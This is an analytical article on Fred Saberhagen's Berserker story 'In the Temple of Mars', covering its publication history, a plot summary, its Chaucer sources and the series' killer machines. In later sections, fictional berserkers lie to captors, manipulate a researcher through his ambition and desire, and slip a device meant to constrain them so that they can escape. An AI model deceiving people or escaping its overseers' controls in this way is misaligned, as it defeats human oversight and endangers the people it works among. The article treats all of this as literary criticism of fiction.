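# Fred Saberhagen's "In the Temple of Mars" and the control of minds in the Berserker stories

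## What is "In the Temple of Mars", and where was it first published?

"In the Temple of Mars" is a science fiction story by the American writer Fred Saberhagen (1930–2007). It first appeared in the April 1966 issue of the magazine *If* and belongs to his Berserker series, about ancient automated warships that keep killing long after their builders have died out. In this story, people who worship the machines use a hidden device to fill a prisoner with murderous hatred, with no such warship present. The title comes from Geoffrey Chaucer's *Knight's Tale*, which describes at length a temple to Mars, the Roman god of war.

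### Printings

The date of first publication, April 1966, is secure. Author Wars' *If, April 1966*, an entry in an online bibliography, lists the issue as volume 16, number 4, the magazine's 101st, with Frederik Pohl as editor. The entry is a secondary source, but its note on the cover draws on a scan of the contents page, and its numbering agrees with the magazine's own. The November 1965 issue of Worlds of If (1965), as the magazine also called itself, is number 96, volume 15, number 11, and describes the magazine as a monthly. The issue five months later would therefore be number 101, volume 16, number 4.

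Gold Star Publications sold the same issue in Britain as the February 1967 issue, for three shillings and sixpence. According to Author Wars' *If, February 1967 (UK)*, only the date, the price and the advertisements differ. The British printing does not show a year, and the bibliography takes 1967 from a reference work. By then American readers could already buy the story in *Berserker*, a 190-page paperback collection of eleven stories that Ballantine published in January 1967.

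Author Wars' *In the Temple of Mars* lists the later printings. Ace reissued *Berserker* in 1985. Waldenbooks included the story with three others in Saberhagen's collection *Berserker Attack* (1987), and Tor included it in *Berserker Lies* in 1991. In 1998 Baen published *Berserkers: The Beginning*, which combines all of the 1967 book with a later collection, *The Ultimate Enemy* (1979).

Saberhagen seems unlikely to have substantially rewritten the story between magazine and book. He retitled two of the other stories for the collection but kept this one's title. Author Wars lists every printing under a single entry, with no mention of a revised version, and SF Encyclopedia's *Saberhagen, Fred* marks several of his novels as revised or expanded, but not *Berserker*. Bibliographies seldom record small changes of wording, however, so only a line-by-line comparison of the two printings would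 rule those out.

### Saberhagen and the start of the series

Saberhagen came from Chicago, served in the US Air Force during the Korean War and worked as an electronics technician at Motorola from 1958 to 1962. He began writing fiction seriously while at Motorola, and *Galaxy* magazine published his first story, "Volume PAA-PYX", in February 1961. From 1967 to 1973 he was an editor at the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, for which he wrote the original entry on science fiction. He later wrote long-running series about magic swords and a sympathetic Dracula, but according to the SF Encyclopedia, readers still remember him best for the berserkers. He was still writing about them in *Rogue Berserker* (2005), two years before his death.

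*If* was the junior companion magazine to *Galaxy*. According to *Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers*, an article on the series' magazine years, Pohl's predecessor, Horace Gold, paid more for *Galaxy* stories and sent the leftovers to *If*. Pohl inherited both magazines and used *If* to develop new writers, promising a new author's first story in every issue. Ten of the eleven stories in the 1967 collection ran in *If*. The other, "Goodlife", appeared in *Worlds of Tomorrow*, a third magazine Pohl edited.

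The series began in January 1963 with "Fortress Ship", in which a pilot has to keep control of his ship while a berserker attacks his brain. That story and the ones that soon followed introduced the series' vocabulary. A berserker is a self-directing war machine, often a huge spaceship, that a vanished species built to destroy all life. The word originally meant a Norse warrior who fought in a frenzy. A berserker's mind beam disturbs or blocks human thought at a distance. Berserkers call living beings who serve them goodlife and those who resist them badlife. In "Goodlife", the word is also the name of a man whom a berserker has kept since he was a small child and taught to hate human beings.

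The eleven stories came out over three years and eight months. The dates below are those in *Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers*.

| Issue of *If*, unless noted | Title in the 1967 book |
|---|---|
| January 1963 | "Without a Thought" (in the magazine, "Fortress Ship") |
| December 1963 (*Worlds of Tomorrow*) | "Goodlife" |
| August 1964 | "The Peacemaker" (in the magazine, "The Life Hater") |
| March 1965 | "Stone Place" |
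| April 1965 | "What T and I Did" |
| May 1965 | "Sign of the Wolf" |
| August 1965 | "Patron of the Arts" |
| November 1965 | "Masque of the Red Shift" |
| January 1966 | "Mr. Jester" |
| April 1966 | "In the Temple of Mars" |
| September 1966 | "The Face of the Deep" |

### What the book added

For the collection, Saberhagen wrote a new introduction and new short linking passages, all in the voice of the Third Historian of the Carmpan, a peaceful alien species. The copyright page of Saberhagen's posthumous selection *Of Berserkers, Swords & Vampires* (2009) dates the introductions to *Berserker* and to "Stone Place" to 1967, and "Stone Place" itself to *If* in 1965.

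Saberhagen's *Berserker* (1967) opens with the Historian thanking the human race for defending his world. He says he has been in contact with the minds of people and machines, past and present, and has pieced together a fragmentary vision of the war from them. He admits that he often does not understand what he perceives, but insists that it is true. This makes him a practical narrator for eleven separate stories with different heroes and planets, because he can move freely among them and report what a traitor thinks in private.

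The linking passages are brief. In the one before "Sign of the Wolf", the Historian's mind wanders, unable to help, over a backward people as helpless as their sheep, when a berserker descends on them like a wolf. The story then opens on a boy of sixteen guarding a flock at night from an actual wolf. Another passage, which serves as the sample for Saberhagen's *Berserkers* (1998), begins with the remark that for most men the war brought "no miracles of healing". It probably belongs between "The Peacemaker" and "Stone Place". In "The Peacemaker", a berserker demands a piece of a dying man's flesh so that it can breed a disease to kill everyone on his planet, but according to TV Tropes it only cures him of cancer. In the same passage, the Historian describes the war as a steady pressure that deforms people and turns some of them into brutes. This description suits "In the Temple of Mars" well,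 since the danger in that story comes from people the war has warped.

### Karlsen, Nogara and the hypermass

"In the Temple of Mars" assumes knowledge of some earlier events in the series, most of which concern Johann Karlsen, who commanded the human fleet that defeated the berserkers at the Stone Place, a dark nebula. Saberhagen told that story in "Stone Place", a novelette in the March 1965 issue of Worlds of If. The victory did not end the war, but without it the berserkers might have wiped out intelligent life in the known galaxy.

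"Masque of the Red Shift" opens seven years after the battle. Karlsen's half-brother, Felipe Nogara, rules so many worlds that people say he runs the galaxy. Karlsen has governed a rebellious system called Flamland for him, and has done it so well that both Nogara's friends and his enemies have come to love Karlsen. Nogara fears that Karlsen will become ambitious sooner or later, though he does not believe Karlsen is plotting anything. He cannot bring himself to kill Karlsen, so he has doctors freeze him alive, announces that a plague has struck him down, and sends for the coffin.

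He receives it on his flagship, the *Nirvana*, beyond the edge of the galaxy, where he has gone to inspect the hypermass, an invisible star with perhaps a billion times the mass of the sun. Its gravity lets no visible light escape, so observers can locate it only by the dust that pours into it and by how it distorts the view of the galaxies behind it. Readers today would call it a black hole, a term that came into general use a few years after the story.

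A second courier ship is taking the captured rebel leader Janda and his sister Lucinda to the *Nirvana* as prisoners. The political police of Oliver Mical, who is to succeed Karlsen as governor, have brainwashed Janda so thoroughly that he cannot speak or feed himself. A small vessel that looks nothing like a berserker hails the courier, claims to be in distress, and sends over a boarding party of machines. The controlling machine tells the courier's captain, Thurman Holt, that the berserkers built it with one prime goal, "to bring about with certainty Karlsen's death". It has heard that Karlsen is already dead and wants proof.

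To get the proof, the machine needs an agent who can pass for human at close quarters, and its artificial man fools nobody. It therefore kills Janda and rebuilds his body with metal bones, a computer in the skull and cameras behind the eyes. It could not imitate a healthy man, but it can imitate Janda because Mical's police brainwashed him.

Aboard the *Nirvana*, Nogara's courtiers hold a masked feast. They dress the supposed prisoner as a Norse berserker for a joke, and one of them starts peeling the skin from his cheek with a jeweled knife. The dead face comes off, exposing the machine, which starts killing everyone within reach. Nogara, with one arm broken, wrecks it with a handgun. Lucinda wants to trade Karlsen's body for Holt's crew, whom the berserker is holding in a lifeboat outside. Nogara refuses, tells her that Karlsen is alive, and gives her the key to the coffin. He warns her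 that the berserker will never release its prisoners, saying "Berserker's like me."

Karlsen wakes, takes a fast launch and shows himself to the berserker, correctly judging that it will not waste a shot on hostages while he is in sight. The courier ship, now under the berserker's control, chases him into the pull of the hypermass, and both craft redden and disappear. The story's title refers to their reddening light and to Edgar Allan Poe's "The Masque of the Red Death".

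Nogara is more complex than the word "tyrant" suggests. Holt, who dislikes the court, calls him "no mad tyrant" and thinks other governments in the galaxy are worse. But Nogara has removed the one man who could rival him, and he does nothing to stop his courtiers as they prepare to torture a helpless prisoner for entertainment.

"Masque of the Red Shift" was the most prominent story of the series up to then. Author Wars' *Masque of the Red Shift* records a Nebula Award nomination and a place in the anthology *World's Best Science Fiction: 1966*. The story also had the cover of its issue, by Gray Morrow. *Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers* mistakenly dates the berserkers' first cover to a 1974 serial. "In the Temple of Mars" did not get the cover of its issue, April 1966, which went to another contribution, *Earthblood*.

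Karlsen survives his fall into the hypermass, although it looks fatal and the people watching from the *Nirvana* believe he has given his life. "The Face of the Deep", in the September 1966 issue, shows him in orbit around the hypermass, unable to get out under his own power. The magazine had published "In the Temple of Mars" five months earlier. In the book, "The Face of the Deep" comes directly after "In the Temple of Mars" and closes the volume.

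## What happens in the story, and who controls the prisoner's mind?

Two years after Karlsen fell into the hypermass, two groups aboard the same ship secretly plan to go in after him. One wants to rescue him. The other, a detachment of secret police who worship the berserkers, wants to deliver him to the machine that chased him there. The police have also been turning a prisoner named Jor into an assassin. They control his mind with a device hidden on the ship, and the one berserker in the plot never comes near him.

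### Two plans for one ship

The *Nirvana II* is Felipe Nogara's new flagship, on its way to him at the edge of the galaxy. It carries some forty young captives who will fight to the death as gladiators in the ship's arena for his amusement. About two dozen of his secret police are also aboard, under an officer called Katsulos. They outnumber everyone else on the ship two to one, not counting the prisoners.

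High Admiral Hemphill, who cares only about destroying berserkers, explains the rescue plan to Mitchell Spain, a journalist who was a marine captain at the Stone Place. Over the past year, scientists have photographed the region around the hypermass with long-wave telescopes. One picture shows a speck like a raindrop in a line of dust. Hemphill believes this is Karlsen's launch, circling about a hundred million miles from the center once every three hours, with the berserker-controlled courier ship stuck behind it in the same line. Karlsen had equipment to freeze himself, and time may also be passing very slowly for him. No ship with ordinary engines can reach him, but the *Nirvana II* has the most powerful engines ever built, and in theory they are strong enough.

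Hemphill plans to try before he hands the ship over, since Nogara wanted Karlsen out of the way. The captain has agreed to help, and Hemphill's rank lets him give orders on any ship if he says he is acting against berserkers. Hemphill has told the police nothing. He expects them to object because they are Nogara's men, and he does not suspect them of serving anyone else.

Lucinda, who saw Karlsen disappear, is also aboard. In a corridor she meets Katsulos and another officer leading a prisoner, Jor, who is dressed in chain mail. She calls the officers Nogara's vultures. While they are attending to her, Jor elbows one of them in the stomach, knocks Katsulos down and runs. Katsulos puts guards on the bridge, the engine room and the lifeboats, and asks Hemphill and Spain to stay near their cabins. These precautions are reasonable with a dangerous man loose, but they would also help someone about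 to seize the ship. Lucinda searches the passages, whispering Jor's name until he answers, and starts bringing him food.

### How the cult conditions Jor

The story opens inside one of Jor's sessions, before the reader knows who he is. "Waves of confusion" leave him unable to tell who or where he is, or to decide whether he wants to resist. Rough voices chant verses about a dead forest and a temple of Mars, and he sees both. Inside the temple, machines slaughter women, and animals devour children. He strides through it as a conqueror and enjoys it all, though he becomes aware that his own mind "was building it all from the words of the chant".

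The device breaks down Jor's judgment and compels him to respond. It does not have to transmit pictures, because the verses supply a subject and his imagination produces them. This may be why the vision has such a hold on him afterward.

When the pressure lifts, Jor is lying in a round room with scenes of bloodshed painted all the way around the wall, and he is dressed like the bronze statue of Mars behind the altar. Someone drops a sword beside him. With the vision still fresh, he cannot keep away from the sword. A door opens in the mural, a figure in a plain, neat uniform comes in, and Jor hacks it apart. It does not bleed, because it is a plastic dummy. Then the hilt grows too hot to hold, and he lets go. He knows he has done all this many times before.

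Katsulos now comes in and tests Jor by asking him who he is, who Katsulos is and where they are. Jor answers obediently, and adds that he is supposed to kill or die in front of Nogara. Katsulos shows a colleague a chart of Jor's brain rhythms, which the cult keeps on file, and sends Jor back to his cell. As the guards lead him out, Jor is already forgetting the session, but he is more determined than ever to hit back at them.

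Katsulos stays behind to gather up the dummy and crushes its thin, serious face so that no outsider can recognize it. In the next scene Hemphill appears, with a thin, serious face and a plain uniform, so a careful reader can work out that he is the intended victim well before one of the cultists names him.

In hiding, Jor tells Lucinda what he can remember. Every day or so the police put him in the temple, drive him mad and confront him with the image of a man, always with the same face and uniform. He has to destroy it with a sword, a gun or his hands. When they throw a switch he starts killing like a berserker, and he has no choice. He believes that the cultists also go into the temple on their own, turn on the madness and wallow in it. His captors want him to seem normal. A man who seems normal until someone throws a switch can get close to an admiral, and if a crazed gladiator killed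 Hemphill, few people would think to blame the police. In "Masque of the Red Shift" a berserker had to rebuild a corpse to get an agent that close to its target, whereas the cult uses a living man.

Lucinda saw in that story what Nogara's brainwashers did to her brother Janda. She tells Jor that he is nothing like that and will recover.

### The revolt

While the police are scattered through the ship looking for Jor, Spain takes his camera to the arena. Three buildings the size of small houses stand at equal distances behind the top row of seats. One contains a bronze goddess rising from green waves and paintings of every kind of human love. Another has scenes of hunting and of women giving birth, and a goddess with a bow. The paintings in the third show only people suffering and dying.

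At the door of the third building, Spain feels a physical sensation like the berserker mind beam that once attacked him, much weaker but carrying something worse than confusion. It fades slowly, like the charge left in a machine that has been switched off. He decides that the building holds a hate projector.

The ship's records identify the designer as the late Oliver Mical, a student of the classical world and the brainwashing expert whose police had broken Janda. According to the records, Mical based the three buildings on Chaucer's *Knight's Tale*. The records list no device in any of the buildings that could affect a mind. Then the automatic voice reads out a passage about the temple of Mars, and Spain remembers recently hearing that name in connection with a new secret cult that worships the berserkers.

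By now Katsulos is standing behind him, smiling. He continues the poem in translation and then tries to convert Spain. He says that the statue is just a symbol, but that the god is new and real, fights with death rays and missiles, descends from life and has every right to feed on it. He claims that people who give themselves up to one of its "units", a single berserker, die in the flesh and become immortal in the god. He also reveals that the cult plans to take the ship, free the berserker from its orbit, and hand over Karlsen, whom he calls badlife, and then themselves.

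Spain attacks him, dodges his shots and escapes through the temple of Venus. He finds Hemphill in Nogara's cabin with a dead policeman propped against the wall. Hemphill had guessed that a ruler like Nogara would keep a master control for himself, and he found it in the desk. It overrides the bridge and the engine room, which the cult has captured, and works most of the ship's doors. Neither side can now take the ship anywhere. The cult is besieging the surviving crew in their quarters.

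The forty gladiators could decide the fight, but Hemphill cannot unlock their cells from the desk. Then he and Spain see on a hidden camera that Jor and Lucinda are heading for the guardroom next to the cells, and Hemphill opens the door for them. Katsulos is also watching. His men have removed the painted panels from the inside of the temple of Mars to reach the machinery, and he orders them to turn the beam on Jor, expecting Jor to kill everyone in the guardroom. They rig up a directional antenna. When one of them asks whether this is the man they were training to murder Hemphill, Katsulos says yes and adds that they have his brain rhythms on record. Presumably the record lets them tune the beam to him.

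The beam reaches Jor just as he takes hold of the keys. The others feel nothing. They have never had the repeated treatment, and they are wildly excited because Hemphill has appeared on the guardroom screen to promise them freedom and Karlsen's return. Jor drops the keys, grabs an automatic weapon and fires once at Hemphill's image, as the cult has trained him to do.

Lucinda kneels in front of him and tells him that she loves him and that he loves her. She adds that even if they make him kill her, he must remember that she knows it. He cannot aim the gun at her. He feels a healing power working against the rage, remembers pictures he once saw in the temple of Venus, and concludes that someone has switched on a second machine in there, a counter-projector. He fights harder, forces his fingers open and drops the gun.

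Once the gladiators are free and armed, the fight is soon over. None of the cultists tries to surrender. Katsulos and his two assistants make their last stand in the temple of Mars, with recorded voices roaring the chant and the projector at full power. They may have hoped to drive their attackers into a self-destructive fury, or they may have left it running as an act of worship. Either way, they take its full force themselves, and when Spain gets through the door he has to look away for a moment. If Jor was right that they used the machine for pleasure, the rule that protected the gladiators also explains the cultists' end, because conditioning makes a person vulnerable and they had been conditioning themselves.

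The story ends before Karlsen's rescue. Hemphill, entirely satisfied, wants to check the bridge and the engine room, clean up and get under way.

### People work the machine

Humans manipulate the prisoner, Jor, although short descriptions of the story often wrongly say that a berserker does. Mical designed the temples. Katsulos and his men run the sessions, question Jor afterward, record his brain rhythms and aim the beam. The nearest berserker is stuck in orbit around the hypermass, and there is no sign that the cult has ever been in contact with it.

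Readers could easily make the mistake of thinking that a berserker controls Jor's mind, because the story's imagery suggests it. Saberhagen describes the temple in Jor's vision as steel, "curved in the dread shape of a berserker's hull". The blurb for the 1967 collection on Saberhagen's official site introduces the berserkers as "Guided by self-aware computers more intelligent than any human", which would also lead readers to expect a machine behind the mind control.

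The origin of the hate projector is harder to establish. Spain wonders whether people, having learned with some difficulty to shield their ships against the berserkers' weapon, have deliberately brought it inside one. His only evidence is that the weapon and the projector feel alike. Mical knew a great deal about breaking minds and may not have needed berserker technology. Spain reasons that someone must have built the projector in secret, because it is missing from the records. The temple of Mars has thicker walls than the other two, which suggests that Mical's design left room for it. But Spain considers that Mical may have meant it only to liven up Nogara's games, in which case the cult could have taken it over later. Nothing in the story shows that Mical was a believer. Even if the projector is a copy of a berserker weapon, people built it and switch it on.

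### Chaucer's three temples

In the *Knight's Tale*, two cousins, Palamon and Arcite, are prisoners of Duke Theseus of Athens. They see his sister-in-law Emelye from their cell window, and both fall in love with her. Theseus eventually has them fight for her in a tournament, each with a hundred men. He builds a round arena with places of worship for Venus, Mars and Diana, and Mical's arena copies this arrangement. Before the fight, Palamon asks Venus for Emelye, and Arcite asks Mars for victory. Emelye asks Diana to let her stay unmarried or, failing that, to give her to the man who truly loves her.

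Mars grants Arcite the victory he prayed for, but Saturn then intervenes on the side of Venus. Arcite's horse throws him and falls on him, and as he dies he tells Emelye to marry Palamon.

Katsulos and his men come to a similar end. They devote themselves to Mars, expect to die for him, and find both Mars and death in their own temple, without reaching the berserker that was supposed to make them immortal. Jor is harder to place because he starts as Mars's man, dressed as the god and trained to kill, but ends up with the woman, like Palamon. Lucinda has no second suitor on board, unless one counts Karlsen. She fell in love with him in about ten minutes two years earlier, but while talking to Jor she realizes she can no longer picture Karlsen's face. Diana has a temple and some hounds but doesn't affect the plot.

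Chaucer's description of the temple of Mars suits the hate projector well. He presents the temple as part of a forest scene painted on a wall, but his narrator soon begins to report what he saw there, as though he had walked into the picture. Jor does the same under the influence of the beam. Some of the horrors Spain sees on the walls also come from the poem, including the pig eating a child and the men in togas, who are presumably murdering Julius Caesar. Katsulos, who came up behind Spain smiling and armed, recites to him Chaucer's line about a smiling man with a knife under his cloak.

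### The missing counter-projector

After the fight Jor tries to thank Spain for switching on the counter-projector, but Spain has no idea what he is talking about. Left alone in the arena, Jor looks at the temple of Venus and sees that its walls are too thin to hide any such machine. Nobody could have turned one on, either. The ship's records would not settle whether it existed, because they omit the hate projector too. Then Lucinda calls Jor and he hurries off, which leaves open what saved him.

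Love is the obvious answer, and the order of events supports it. Jor's aim fails as soon as Lucinda first speaks to him, before he has thought of a counter-projector. The healing power comes after her second appeal, followed by the pictures from the temple of Venus. With his theory about the machine, Jor is trying to explain a change that has already begun.

Belief probably still helped him, much as a sugar pill can help a patient who believes in it. Once he thinks a machine is on his side, he tries with all his strength, and he feels the power of Venus growing even as Mars gets louder. The linking passage after the story favors this reading. In it, the Carmpan Historian says that people always project their beliefs and feelings onto the world they see, while machines can detect every wavelength as it is. He adds that human eyes still see more than lenses do. The magazine's readers did not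 have the linking passages.

Jor's recovery also has a less romantic explanation, which no one in the story puts forward. The cult had trained him to destroy one man, Hemphill, recognizable by his face and uniform, and in the guardroom he destroys Hemphill's image with his first shot. Lucinda looks nothing like Hemphill, and in the session that opens the story, the exercise ends when Jor kills the dummy, after which he drops his weapon. Katsulos expected a general massacre, but he had not conditioned Jor for one. Jor's will had also survived the treatment. He had kept his grudge through every session, and one of the guards remarked on how bitter his answers always were. Lucinda is still necessary, since the beam is on him and getting stronger when he lets go of the gun. But these details make his recovery easier to believe, given that he and Lucinda have known each other for little more than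 a day.

The story's design requires Venus to win because she wins in Chaucer. Half a minute after everyone has left, the intercom announces that the emergency is over and resumes Spain's interrupted inquiry about the temples. The automatic voice reads Palamon's prayer to two hundred empty seats. In it, he tells Venus that he does not care whether he wins or loses as long as he can hold his lady in his arms.

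## How do the berserkers pursue their goal, and what use do they have for people?

The berserkers have one fixed goal, to destroy all life, but they constantly vary their tactics so that nobody can predict them. They repair and copy themselves, and they lie whenever it helps. They also keep some people alive, in one case from childhood into adulthood, because people can give them information and do things for them that they cannot manage alone.

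### The builders and their war

In *Without a Thought* (1963), Saberhagen gives the machines very little history. They are left over from a war between "unknown interstellar empires", fought too long ago for Earth calendars to be much use in dating it. Their builders ordered them to destroy all life and meant to release them in enemy territory to do whatever damage they could. The builders are long dead by the time of the story, which does not explain what killed them.

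Saberhagen had given the berserkers little thought before he first wrote about them. In his essay *The Berserker Story* (1977), he recalls that in the early summer of 1962 he was well into a story about a computer made of boxes and beads when he realized he had not yet named or described the enemy his hero was going to destroy. He typed a new opening paragraph off the top of his head. At the time he believed that automated war machines that no one can turn off were his own idea, but he later thought that Theodore Sturgeon had probably used them in "There Is No Defense" (1948).

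Later accounts add to the history but do not agree. According to the blurb for the 1967 collection on Saberhagen's official site, two alien races fought "a war of mutual extinction", which the berserkers ended. The blurb may be much later than the book. *Berserker Base*, a 1985 anthology by several writers, calls the Builders' enemies the Red Race. There, the machines exterminate the Red Race and soon afterward the Builders, who had either failed to protect themselves from their own weapon or lost their protection through some malfunction. In *Berserker Kill* (1993), a few Builders have survived in suspended animation, and according to Kirkus Reviews (1993), two groups of humans ally with them.

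In the 1963 version, the order outlasted the people who gave it because it covers everything alive, not just a particular enemy. Winning the war would not complete it, and nobody has to renew it. One later explanation, which nothing in the first story suggests, is that a malfunction removed the Builders' protection. In that case, the berserkers are carrying out a broader order than the one they received.

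### Self-repair, copying and chance

The first berserker in the series is wearing out. It is almost as wide as New Jersey, but people have blown holes in it the size of Manhattan. A thousand years earlier, it would easily have defeated the ships that now hold it off. If every berserker were like this, people would eventually destroy them all, and the series would have to end.

Saberhagen gave the berserkers secret automated bases, where they repair and improve themselves and build new machines. When Pohl read "Stone Place", he worried that its great human victory had finished them off. Saberhagen hadn't intended that, and recalls that they came back from near-extinction "as briskly as dandelions". He compares the series to football seasons, in which last year's results no longer count.

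A berserker's goal is fixed, but its tactics are unpredictable. In "Without a Thought", people believe that a berserker chooses its battle plan by the random decay of atoms in a block of radioactive material deep inside it. No one can predict when a particular atom will decay, so even an enemy with complete blueprints could not work out the machine's next move.

To stay unpredictable, a berserker must sometimes choose a worse move, because an opponent can anticipate a machine that always makes the best one. At one point in the story, a berserker has a pilot at its mercy and does not attack. He may have fooled it, or it may have been avoiding the obvious move.

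### The checkers game

The pilot is Del Murray, a computer specialist alone in a small fighter. He and the two-man crew of another ship, *Foxglove*, are holding the berserker half a light-year from a sun with defenseless colonies. If they withdraw, it can leap to the colonies and destroy them. People have learned from experience to attack a berserker with three ships at once, and the third ship, *Gizmo*, is about eight hours away.

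The berserker's best weapon against Del is its mind beam, which takes effect slowly, works for about two hours and then has to stay off for about as long. The beam leaves any brain, human or electronic, unable to plan or predict, and the victim does not notice. Del therefore cannot leave the ship to its computers. He relies on Newton, an alien animal like a large dog with an ape's forelegs, which can carry out long sequences of trained actions but cannot learn anything abstract. When Del feels the beam coming, he gives a command, and Newton fastens Del's hands to the chair and takes the ship through evasive maneuvers. To get free, Del has to recite a passage from the Gettysburg Address that is too long for anyone under the beam to recite.

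This gets them through the first attack. The berserker then proposes a simplified game of checkers by radio, on a small board with few pieces, and says that if Del plays well enough it will not kill him right away. *Foxglove*'s commander realizes that the berserker will use the game to tell whether Del's mind is still working while it turns up the beam and tries different settings, and that it will attack as soon as his play breaks down.

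Del starts by drawing a set of cards showing every position Newton could face, each with an arrow for the best move. Then he sees, as the commander has, that the plan is flawed because Newton would always make the same move in the same position. A person makes mistakes, changes strategy and improves with practice, and the berserker has probably heard of animals like Newton.

So Del builds a system that learns from its losses. He takes a couple of hundred small boxes and puts a diagram of one position on each, with a different-colored arrow for every possible move. Each box holds six beads of each color. Newton finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead without looking, makes the move of that color and leaves the bead out until the game ends. If he loses, he throws away every bead he drew in that game, which makes those moves less likely in future. Good moves also lose beads when a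 later mistake spoils the game, but bad moves lose them more often. The berserker has insisted on always moving first, which reduces the number of positions Del has to prepare for.

Newton loses the first four games, draws the fifth, loses a few more, and then draws every game. The berserker turns up the beam's power and tries other settings, but the play does not get worse, so it holds off attacking. *Gizmo* arrives five minutes late, and its joint attack with *Foxglove* forces the berserker to shut off the beam. Del, free again, fires his missiles, and the berserker is soon a cloud of gas.

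The boxes closely resemble a machine that the British computer scientist Donald Michie built from about three hundred matchboxes in 1961 to play noughts and crosses. Saberhagen's version seems to learn too fast. He mentions only seven losses before draws become the usual result, and removing a single bad move from a single box would take six. But the principle is sound, and it explains why the beam doesn't affect the game. The boxes never plan or predict anything, so the beam has no such ability to take away. The berserker has devised a good test for a trained animal, but it assumes that anything that learns must have a mind.

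### What people are for

The simplest thing the berserkers get from people is language. In the introduction to the 1967 book, Saberhagen's Carmpan Historian recalls that human beings first heard the machines as strange radio voices that spoke only in mathematics. The berserker that challenges Del speaks English, in a cracked voice pieced together from recordings of prisoners of both sexes and various ages. *Foxglove*'s commander sees no reason to think it kept the prisoners alive once it had learned to talk.

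Berserkers keep other captives alive longer. In "Patron of the Arts", a berserker asks the painter Piers Herron why he was aboard the ship it captured and why he did not fight. Herron, who despises most of humanity, answers freely. A man who does not resist might become goodlife, which would give the berserker good reason to keep talking to him.

"Goodlife" shows how a berserker can make a servant by raising a human to hate other people. According to Dark Worlds Quarterly, the plan starts to fail when the machine brings in two captives, a man and a woman, and Goodlife is drawn to them. The man is Hemphill, the future high admiral, who is looking for a way to blow up the berserker from inside. Someone who hates his own species could be very useful against it, but Goodlife's hatred depends partly on his never having known other people.

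In "Goodlife," the machine spends years raising the child and controls everything the child learns. The berserkers in two stories from the 1970s are in a much weaker position. One lies in pieces on a laboratory bench and the other has no weapons, so they have to win over people who could leave.

In *Some Events at the Templar Radiant* (1979), Georgicus Sabel studies a strange light called the Radiant, at the center of a huge hollow fortress. Berserkers once occupied the fortress for several centuries. Sabel has found one half buried in melted rock and taken most of its brain to his laboratory, hoping that its memory contains old images of the light. Contact with a berserker is punishable by death there, so he keeps his find secret.

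The machine offers to trade information "in return for lives to be destroyed". Sabel brings a laboratory animal, but the machine demands a human life and refuses to trade when he won't provide one. He has expected this and has been recording how the machine's brain works. He reasons that the Builders must sometimes have needed to approach their own machines safely, and has his computer look for the method. The answer is a small red cylinder of a cesium compound, which is supposed to suspend the order to kill for thirty years, the half-life of the radioactive cesium in it.

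Sabel takes the brain back to the wreck, reconnects it, inserts the cylinder and supplies a little power. "Now I am constrained," the berserker tells him. It obeys when he orders it to stop trying to restart its own power supply. But the recording it gives him is gibberish, because he forgot to tell it to make the images readable. He hides the recording in the apartment of Greta Thamar, a dancer he has slept with, and the police arrest her and extract her memories by force. Sabel considers speaking up for her but keeps quiet.

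On his next visit the machine shows him a picture of a beautiful woman and identifies her as Helen Dardan, a legendary queen who lived centuries earlier. It says it was sent to kill her and that she may still be alive in suspended animation nearby. Sabel finds her, wakes her and falls in love. Back at the laboratory, his computer matches the light in the picture to the Radiant as it was only thirty-eight days earlier. The woman is a prostitute working for a group of goodlife. The berserker had used the power Sabel gave it to call them for help, and she has kept him busy while they dug it out. The police arrive, stun everyone in the tent and congratulate themselves on their catch. Sabel can barely speak. He sees the cylinder in the goodlife leader's pocket, with a cut wire sticking out of it, and hears the berserker coming through the rock.

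At first the berserker asks openly for lives. When that fails, it gets power by exploiting Sabel's ambition, then gains time by exploiting his longing for Helen. He thinks he is interrogating it, but he has given it most of what it needs to escape. The goodlife supply the rest, and they seem to need no persuading, since they call it "the Master".

The other berserker also relies on worship, on a far larger scale. Saberhagen's novel *Berserker's Planet* (1975) takes place about five hundred years after the battle of the Stone Place, on a world where a berserker with no weapons and a ruined star drive has gone into hiding. According to the novel's blurb, it escaped, damaged, from the Stone Place, but according to the opening chapter, Karlsen later fought another berserker fleet near this planet, so it may have come from that later battle. A cult has since grown up that regards death as the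 only good.

Oscar Schoenberg, a rich man, arrives in his private ship, the *Orion*, with five companions. He has come to hunt and to watch a tournament in which local warriors fight to the death in honor of the god Thorun. According to the Skulls in the Stars review, *Berserker's Planet, by Fred Saberhagen* (2025), the berserker has arranged the tournament as a trap. It wants the ship so it can leave the planet and go back to killing. In a chapter on Baen's site, the cult's high priest, Andreas, puts pressure on Schoenberg, who protests that the authorities on other worlds would punish him for using advanced weapons in a local war. Andreas replies that he is the only authority who matters here.

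This cult has a berserker behind it, unlike Katsulos's cult in "In the Temple of Mars". The tournament suits the machine because it gets people to kill one another and attracts visitors with spaceships. Religion also has an advantage over the upbringing in "Goodlife", which works on one person at a time and fails once he meets others. Believers can pass their faith on for centuries, and the machine can wait that long because it does not age.

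### Can a berserker's purpose be changed?

"Mr. Jester" suggests that a berserker can lose its order to kill, though only by accident. At a hidden shipyard, automatic machinery salvages the brain of a wrecked berserker and installs it in a new hull. The machinery has no information about a safety switch that the Builders put in the brain so that they could survive testing their own weapons, and the move resets it. The berserker starts up with enough firepower to sterilize a planet but no order to use it. It then meets a man whose humorless government has punished him for trying to make people laugh, and he persuades it to help him make them laugh.

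The machine is as intelligent and powerful as any other berserker, so in this story the urge to kill comes from a single order that a switch can turn off, not from intelligence or from being a machine. The berserker has already lost this goal when it meets the jester, so it can take on his without being talked out of its own.

Sabel's cylinder rests on the same idea, that the Builders must have left themselves a way into their machines. It is unclear whether the cylinder works. The goodlife remove it, which suggests that it was having some effect, but the berserker keeps deceiving Sabel while it is apparently still in place. Perhaps it suspends the order to kill without making the machine honest or obedient, so the berserker can still arrange to be freed. Saberhagen (1985) returns to the idea in *The Berserker Throne*, in which an exiled prince finds a disabled berserker and thinks he has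 cracked its control code. The prince has enemies trying to kill him, and his desperation impairs his judgment.

### Do the berserkers hate life?

The SF Encyclopedia calls the berserkers "implacably life-hating", and "The Peacemaker" was first published as "The Life Hater". The blurb for Saberhagen's collection *The Ultimate Enemy* (1979) calls the human spirit "a source of deep annoyance" to them, but also says that only their prime directive motivates them.

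The stories themselves are more cautious about attributing consciousness or emotion to the berserkers. "Without a Thought" describes the machine's war on life as "unconscious", but a few pages later says the machine is "in some electrical way conscious" of its own damage. Any emotion in its voice comes from the prisoners it recorded. The berserker in Sabel's laboratory speaks in the pleasant tones of his own computer. It says that life is to be destroyed, which Sabel takes as a restatement of its basic program, but it never says it hates anything.

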